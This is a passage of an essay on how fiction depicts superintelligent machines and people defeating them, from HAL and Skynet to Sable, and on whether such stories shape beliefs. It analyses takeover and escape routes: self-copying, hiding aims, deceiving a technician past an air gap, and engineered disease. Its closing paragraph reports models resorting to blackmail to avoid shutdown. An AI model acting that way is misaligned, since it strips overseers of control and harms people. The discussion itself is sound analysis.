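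Rorschach's inhabitants, the scramblers, are nine-limbed creatures with far more brainpower than a human, and most of it goes into running their bodies and senses. A person's eyes move in quick jumps, and the brain takes in almost nothing during each one. A scrambler can detect those jumps and move only while they last, so a person can look straight at it and not see it.

Here Watts comes close to showing a superhuman thought. Vision scientists know about the blind moments, so he could get the fact from research papers and needed only to imagine a creature fast and sensitive enough to exploit it. An author can portray the speed and unusual senses that the trick depends on. But unlike a witty remark from a Mind, the trick shows readers a weakness in their own perception that they had never noticed and couldn't correct if they tried.

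The narrator, Siri Keeton, has a job like the work Chiang's editor describes. He turns the work of enhanced specialists into reports for ordinary people by following patterns, without understanding the work himself, so he is something of a Chinese Room too. Through him, Watts can report conclusions while admitting that nobody present can give the reasons for them.

Unlike the other writers here, Watts challenges the assumption that a greater mind would be a greater person. Leon, Golem and the Minds all have opinions and enjoy being clever. A machine that outthought people might have no inner life for a novelist to describe. Philosophers disagree about whether intelligence on that scale could exist without consciousness, and a novel can't settle the question, but Watts does undermine the common and falsely comforting idea that a mind which chats pleasantly must be something like us.

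### Was Campbell wrong?

The blogger James Wallace Harris thinks Campbell's letter was silly. In a March 2025 post on Classics of Science Fiction replying to Chiang's essay, he notes that Campbell had published stories about space travel and atomic bombs long before either existed. People can't know what it is like to be a dog, he adds, but they can study a dog's senses and work out what it perceives. Writers could treat superhumans the same way, by asking what they would notice and what they would do about it.

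Harris's best examples involve small changes. Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain* is about people genetically engineered not to need sleep. Someone awake 24 hours a day instead of 16 has had as much waking life by age 30 as an ordinary person has had by 45. Kress can show this advantage in full because everyone knows what a few more hours would be worth. Harris also points out that some people already have extraordinary memories or see an extra primary colour, and he expects any future humans to have stronger versions of such traits rather than telepathy.

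He is right that writers can portray a modest improvement, but his comparison with space travel doesn't apply to a large one. A novelist can send a rocket to the Moon without designing a working engine, because readers want the voyage rather than the blueprints. A novelist can also say that a character devised a perfect plan, but showing readers a superhuman plan requires the novelist to have one.

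The comparison with dogs supports Campbell's side better than Harris's. People can work out a dog's view of the world because they have the more capable mind. As Harris says, a dog understands a good deal about its owner. It can tell from the sound of the lead that there will be a walk, but it can't work out why its owner spends so long on a tax return.

Campbell's sentence was still too sweeping. Chiang wrote a fine story about superhuman scientists in which the scientists never appear, and Campbell himself had written "The Idealists", in which the supermen are in disguise. Harris wonders why Campbell would turn Vinge away after serialising A. E. van Vogt's *Slan* in 1940. But the hero of *Slan* can read minds, and an author doesn't need superhuman intelligence to write down the thoughts a character overhears.

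## How do people beat machines in stories, and would it work?

A writer who cannot invent a superhuman plan can still show people defeating one by giving the machine a weakness that the audience can understand. The outcome then depends on whether the heroes find that weakness in time. Some of these weaknesses resemble those of real machines, while others exist only to serve the plot.

### Arguing with the machine

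In the television series *Star Trek* (1966–69), Captain Kirk destroys several computers by talking to them. In "The Changeling" (1967), a space probe called Nomad destroys whatever it judges imperfect, but spares Kirk because it mistakes him for its creator. When Kirk points out the mistake, Nomad follows its own rule and destroys itself. In "I, Mudd" (1967), Kirk tells an android that everything a certain man says is a lie. The man then says that he is lying, and the android breaks down trying to work out whether to believe him.

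The android fails because it can't set aside a question it hasn't answered. Ordinary computers don't have this problem, because the operating system can stop any program that runs too long, even if the program hasn't found an answer. A language model asked about the liar paradox will write a few paragraphs about it and can then take another question.

Kirk's method has some basis in reality, since people do talk current language models into breaking their rules, which is called jailbreaking. KataGo's mistakes with rings of stones also show that a very strong program can have an absurd fault. But another program needed more than a million games to find that fault, whereas Kirk works out each machine's weakness in minutes and succeeds on his first attempt. A superintelligence would also know the liar paradox at least as well as any philosopher.

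The film *WarGames* (1983) has a better argument. A teenager, David Lightman, breaks into a military computer that he thinks belongs to a games company and starts a game of "Global Thermonuclear War". The computer doesn't distinguish the game from reality and begins working out the launch codes for American missiles. Lightman gets it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that good play always ends in a draw. It then runs through its plans for nuclear war, finds that none has a winner, and calls off the launch.

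Lightman succeeds because the machine is trying to win and hasn't worked out that it can't. A superintelligence would have worked that out long before he did. His argument also depends on there being no winning plan. If the computer had found one, the same lesson would have given it a reason to launch.

### Switching it off

Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) shows a simpler method, which is to shut the machine down by hand. HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter, reads the lips of two astronauts discussing whether to disconnect it. It kills one of them outside the ship and cuts off life support to three others in hibernation. The survivor, Dave Bowman, gets back in through an emergency airlock without a helmet and removes HAL's memory units one by one while it pleads with him. *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) credits HAL with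 planting the idea that machines might become too intelligent to control.

Bowman beats HAL because engineers fitted an airlock that a person can work by hand and put the computer's memory within reach, not because he outthinks it. This fits the evidence well, since disconnecting a machine works however clever it is, as long as people can reach every part of it. Bowman can, because HAL's mind is in one room, on a ship far from any other computer.

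A superintelligence on Earth would probably run on computers in more than one place. In *Terminator 3* (2003), the heroes look for the central computer of Skynet, a military AI, so that they can blow it up. They learn too late that Skynet is software running on ordinary computers everywhere, with no centre to destroy. Whether people could switch off a real machine would depend on whether they acted before it had spread, and in *2001: A Space Odyssey* Bowman disconnects HAL only after it has killed four people.

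### Courage and sabotage

In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet has started a nuclear war and lost to human survivors led by John Connor. It sends a robot back to 1984 to kill his mother, Sarah, before he is born. Most records burned in the war, so Skynet knows little more than her name and her city, and the robot hunts the Sarah Connors in the telephone directory one by one. Kyle Reese, a soldier who has followed it through time, dies blowing it apart, and Sarah crushes what is left in a factory press.

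Missing information is a realistic limit, but Skynet destroyed the records itself, and a more patient machine would have copied them before starting the war.

The film gives little detail about how the survivors beat Skynet, apart from crediting Connor's leadership. Guerrillas have often beaten stronger armies, but usually by outlasting an opponent that could go home, which Skynet can't do. Skynet also sends robots into the ruins to shoot people one at a time, the kind of fighting in which bravery helps most. An engineered disease would need no robots, and bravery would be of little use against it.

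The plan in *Terminator 2* (1991) is more plausible. Sarah and John destroy the laboratory whose research will lead to Skynet, with help from the engineer in charge. They act before the machine exists, which gives them the largest possible head start. But they know which laboratory to attack only because visitors from the future have told them, and the plan assumes that nobody else will make the same discovery. With several companies working on similar systems, destroying one laboratory would probably only delay the machine, and in the third film Skynet appears anyway.

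### Old machines and paper

The television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2003–09) begins with a surprise attack by the Cylons, machines that people built and later fought. The Cylons use a weakness they hid in the fleet's new navigation software to switch off the most modern warships before destroying them. *Galactica*, an old ship about to become a museum, survives because its commander never allowed anyone to network its computers. About 50,000 people out of billions escape.

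Its crew still use computers, so they are unaided only in the loose sense. Keeping those computers separate denies the enemy information and control, which it can't get back just by thinking harder. But separate computers also calculate more slowly. In the episode "Scattered" (2005), the crew lose the rest of the fleet and link their computers to calculate its position quickly. The Cylons break in and leave a virus behind.

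A ship with no network connection can still have traitors on board, and some Cylons look exactly like people. Similarly, the malicious program Stuxnet damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, even though the plant's control computers weren't connected to the internet. People apparently carried it in on USB drives, perhaps without knowing. A superintelligence that could persuade or deceive one technician might get into an isolated system the same way.

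The last two *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), combine several of these methods. Their villain is the Entity, an AI that can alter any digital record and imitate any voice. American officials have typists copy their files onto paper. The Entity fools the hero, Ethan Hunt, by imitating a colleague's voice over the radio, and it relies on human followers for physical tasks.

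In the second film, the Entity seizes the world's nuclear weapons and plans to survive a war inside a sealed data vault in South Africa. Hunt recovers its original code from a sunken submarine and combines it with a malicious program a friend wrote. The combined code traps the Entity on a storage drive in the vault, and a pickpocket called Grace has to pull the drive out at exactly the right moment.

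People typically need about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and a processor completes some 750 million clock cycles in that time, so Grace's timing works only because the script makes it work. The plan also fails if the Entity has left a copy of itself anywhere else, and a program preparing for war would have every reason to make copies. The typists are a better idea than the heroics, because a machine can't alter a sheet of paper without getting somebody to do it.

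### Minds in place of computers

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is set about ten thousand years after a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad, in which people destroyed all thinking machines and made it a crime to build another. People called Mentats are now trained to do the work of computers, absorbing huge amounts of information and calculating what is likely to happen.

Mentats never beat a machine in the novel, because the machines were already gone when the Mentats' schools replaced them. Herbert says very little about how the revolt succeeded. One character recalls only that people had handed their thinking to machines, which let other people with machines enslave them, so by that account the enemy was partly human. Mentats can also be fooled. Thufir Hawat, one of the best, follows false evidence to the wrong suspect and misses the real traitor, the family doctor.

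Training can greatly improve a person's memory. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised recalling lists of digits for about 230 hours over a year and a half. He began with the usual seven digits and ended with nearly 80. A keen runner, he remembered groups of digits as running times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could still recall only about six. He had learned a technique for digits, and Mentats would need something far more general.

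The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov satirised the same hope in "The Feeling of Power" (1958). In the distant future, nobody remembers how to do arithmetic without a computer until a low-ranking technician, Myron Aub, works out how to multiply on paper. Earth is in a deadlocked war in which each side's computers counter the other's. A general realises that missiles with human pilots would be lighter and cheaper than missiles with computers, and that people are easier to replace. Aub kills himself when he learns what the army wants.

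The general's plan depends on computers being expensive. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes 100 small multiplications, which is more than eight minutes of work at five seconds each. A cheap chip now multiplies the same numbers in about a billionth of a second. Relearning arithmetic would still help people who had lost their computers or stopped trusting them, but it wouldn't make them a match for an opponent that had kept its own.

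The plans that hold up best against the evidence, such as cutting the power, keeping computers apart and sabotaging the work early, rely on people's control of physical things. Plans that need the heroes to out-argue or out-calculate the machine hold up worst.

### Stories without a fair fight

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), people give up their physical advantages at the start. The United States hands its nuclear missiles to a computer, Colossus, and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy can interfere with it. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine and demands a link. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until it is restored.

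The computer's designer, Charles Forbin, now lives under constant surveillance. He persuades Colossus that he needs privacy with his mistress, who is really a colleague, and they use the time to pass messages. Meanwhile, engineers start replacing missile parts with dummies during routine servicing. In the 1970 film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the machine notices and detonates two warheads in their silos as punishment.

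Colossus hardly needs superhuman intelligence to win. Anyone who controlled the missiles from an impregnable mountain could blackmail the world, and Colossus's makers, guarding against human enemies, removed every way of switching it off. Forbin's plan is sensible, but it has to stay secret for years while Colossus is watching.

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), people don't compete with the machines because they don't realise there could be a contest. Four computers, called the Machines, manage the world's economy and cannot harm humanity. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, worries about small errors: steel production is slightly too high, and a Mexican canal is two months behind schedule. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are trying to make the Machines look bad by ignoring their instructions.

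The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines would have allowed for this. Every act of disobedience becomes data for the next calculation, so they can correct for it without knowing in advance who will disobey. She thinks the Machines, which are kind in this story, caused the errors themselves to ease their opponents out of positions of influence with as little harm as possible. The economic plan is implausibly precise, but correcting course in this way is realistic.

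Yudkowsky and Soares tell a darker story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which hides its aims and copies itself out of the company's control. It acquires money and human helpers, who mostly don't know what they are working for. It then releases an engineered disease that leaves people dependent on AI to develop treatments, and this dependence brings it more computing power. By the time Sable becomes a superintelligence, nobody is able to resist, and everyone dies without a final battle.

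Sable's plan succeeds at every step because Yudkowsky and Soares decided that it would, which is one of the tricks Yudkowsky recommends to writers who need a convincing genius. A real machine would probably have to recover from several failures. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know only how events would end, not the path they would take, which is a case of Vingean uncertainty. So the story illustrates their argument but adds no evidence for it.

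### Why films prefer a close contest

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave a reason to distrust the feeling that people would probably win. If films and novels shape what seems realistic, people will overestimate the chances of whatever makes a good story, which he called "good-story bias". He wrote that humanity's sudden extinction may be much more likely than a victory over an army of robots, but few films show it because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. He suggested treating dull possibilities as more likely than they seem and dramatic ones as less likely.

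A screenwriter can choose whatever handicap makes the contest close, as in an odds game. A film has no plot if the machine wins or is unplugged in the first minute, so because of this bias, stories tend to leave out easy human victories as well as easy defeats. A robot uprising is also a dramatic idea, so correcting for the bias could make a person less worried about machines turning on people, although Bostrom thought the correction might raise estimates of the total risk of human extinction.

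Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, went further and argued that no story can serve as a forecast, however careful its author. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several possibilities, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details, down to the colour of a character's earrings. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true.

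He thinks stories do more damage by setting where people start their reasoning. He compared asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in the film *The Matrix* (1999), to picking one possibility out of about 10³⁰, which takes 100 bits of information. It would make sense to ask about individual possibilities only after 98 bits of evidence had narrowed them to four. People who begin with *The Matrix* skip nearly all of that work. They also start by imagining a long war between two armies, which leaves out the possibility that one side is too far ahead for a war to happen.

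Yudkowsky noticed that people treat such films as if they were history from another planet, not as prophecies. Nobody who saw the *Terminator* films hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, their date for the nuclear war. He caught himself treating fiction as history too, when someone argued that brain–computer interfaces wouldn't make people much cleverer because an enhanced character in one of Vinge's novels hadn't seemed very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional man's injuries as if they were real.

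His warning also applies to his own stories. "That Alien Message" and the account of Sable each describe only one possible future, and a reader who remembers them vividly may overestimate the chances of an effortless takeover.

Film also has practical reasons to make the fight fair. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, points out that screen stories need bodies and that audiences want human dramas. A robot can chase someone down a corridor, which a program spread over ten thousand servers can't do, but its body also gives people something they can destroy, for example by crushing it in a factory press.

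Stories about rebellious machines also borrow from older stories about people. Resenha Crítica's review, *AI Narratives*, quotes the literary scholar Kanta Dihal's view that uprising stories reflect much older accounts of intelligent people used as tools. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers revolt. Ted Chiang, who doesn't find an AI takeover plausible at all, told Stone that people who fear one are attributing the ruthless habits of start-up founders to machines. He may be right about where the image comes from, but a machine could be dangerous for reasons unrelated to how founders behave.

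### What stories are good for

Stories can still raise a possibility that experts have overlooked. Although *WarGames* was wrong about how a machine would reason, it correctly showed that a stranger might break into the military's computers. President Ronald Reagan watched the film in June 1983 and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could really happen. A week later, the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months afterwards, Reagan signed the first presidential directive on computer security.

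*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) defends the genre on similar grounds. Once a story describes a far-fetched danger, people can discuss it openly and either dismiss it or take it more seriously. This answers part of Yudkowsky's complaint, provided somebody then checks the idea, as Reagan's general did.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes simulating a future technology, assigning people at random to different versions of it, and measuring what they do. The paper acknowledges serious doubts about whether people would behave the same way in the real future. The method could show how people might respond to a persuasive machine, but it couldn't show what a superintelligence would do, because the experimenters would have to decide how it behaves.

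### How fiction portrays AI

Killer robots are less typical of science fiction than famous films suggest. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues had seven Japanese specialists choose 115 fictional AI systems that first appeared between 1912 and 2019. They scored each system on traits such as friendliness and generality, using a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and sorted the systems into four groups.

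| Group | Number | Friendliness | Generality | Acts as a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike characters | 46 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Helpers, such as vehicles | 26 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Simple machines | 18 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

HAL is in the helper group and Skynet is in the infrastructure group. The average friendliness across all 115 works is about 0.73, so hostile machines are a minority here. The infrastructure group comes closest to a superintelligence, because its members are general and nearly all networked, but it makes up only about a fifth of the works. Very few of the machines act as a crowd, although running many copies at once may be one of a real machine's main advantages. Osawa and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine an intelligence made of many simpler ones.

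The specialists chose works for variety, influence and originality, so the figures don't describe the stories most people see. Only seven of the 115 systems came from films, and 107 came from Japan or the United States.

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some of them non-fiction, and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. The pair closest to a conflict is the hope that AI will give its owners power over others and the fear that it will turn against them. All four pairs depend on who is in control. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, reported by the Royal Society, also found that control is a recurring theme in films about AI. Neither set of categories records who wins, so neither shows how often people beat the machine.

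### Do these stories change what people believe?

People use films to think about AI. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a study in which most participants, asked what the term brought to mind, described science-fiction films they had seen. Researchers also draw on science fiction. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) examined 121 mentions of fictional robots in computing papers and found that most were neutral or utopian.

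It is harder to establish whether the films change anyone's mind. President Joe Biden watched *Dead Reckoning* in 2023, a few months before he signed an executive order on AI, and an aide said it had given him more to worry about. But his staff were already working on the order. In a 2018 study of American attitudes to autonomous weapons, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had seen more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to the weapons. But people who already disliked such weapons may have remembered the films better or chosen different ones to watch.

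Experiments find that stories have small effects on people's beliefs and attitudes. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled such experiments in 2016. Across 37 comparisons with 7,376 people, reading or watching a story had a correlation of 0.17 with holding beliefs that matched it and 0.19 with holding matching attitudes. The first figure accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences in belief. The stories covered many subjects, some of them were true, and hardly any of this evidence concerns AI.

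More recent experiments use AI to make the story personal. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports that people who used an AI to build a what-if story about a distant policy risk felt closer to the risk, but the effect on their attitudes was less consistent. Each extra standard deviation of closeness went with a difference of 0.62 on the attitude scale for a question about satellites and 0.41 for one about science funding. One suggested reason for the difference between the two is that science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage, so people's views on it were already more settled. If so, another film about a rogue AI may change fewer minds now than *2001* did in 1968.

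Other studies have tested frightening non-fiction. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a group who read articles about severe risks from AI, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly gave AI experts one of four readings, including a vivid account of the near future. Neither design can separate the effect of a story in which people win from the effect of being told about a danger. Good-story bias remains plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it or for the claim that victories like Kirk's or Hunt's make people overconfident.

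Stories may also influence the machines, because language models learn from text that includes a century of fiction about rebellious computers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stone that this could be one reason why models in some experiments resort to blackmail to avoid being switched off, since they may be imitating fictional characters. She added that it might make no difference to the people affected whether the model was role-playing.
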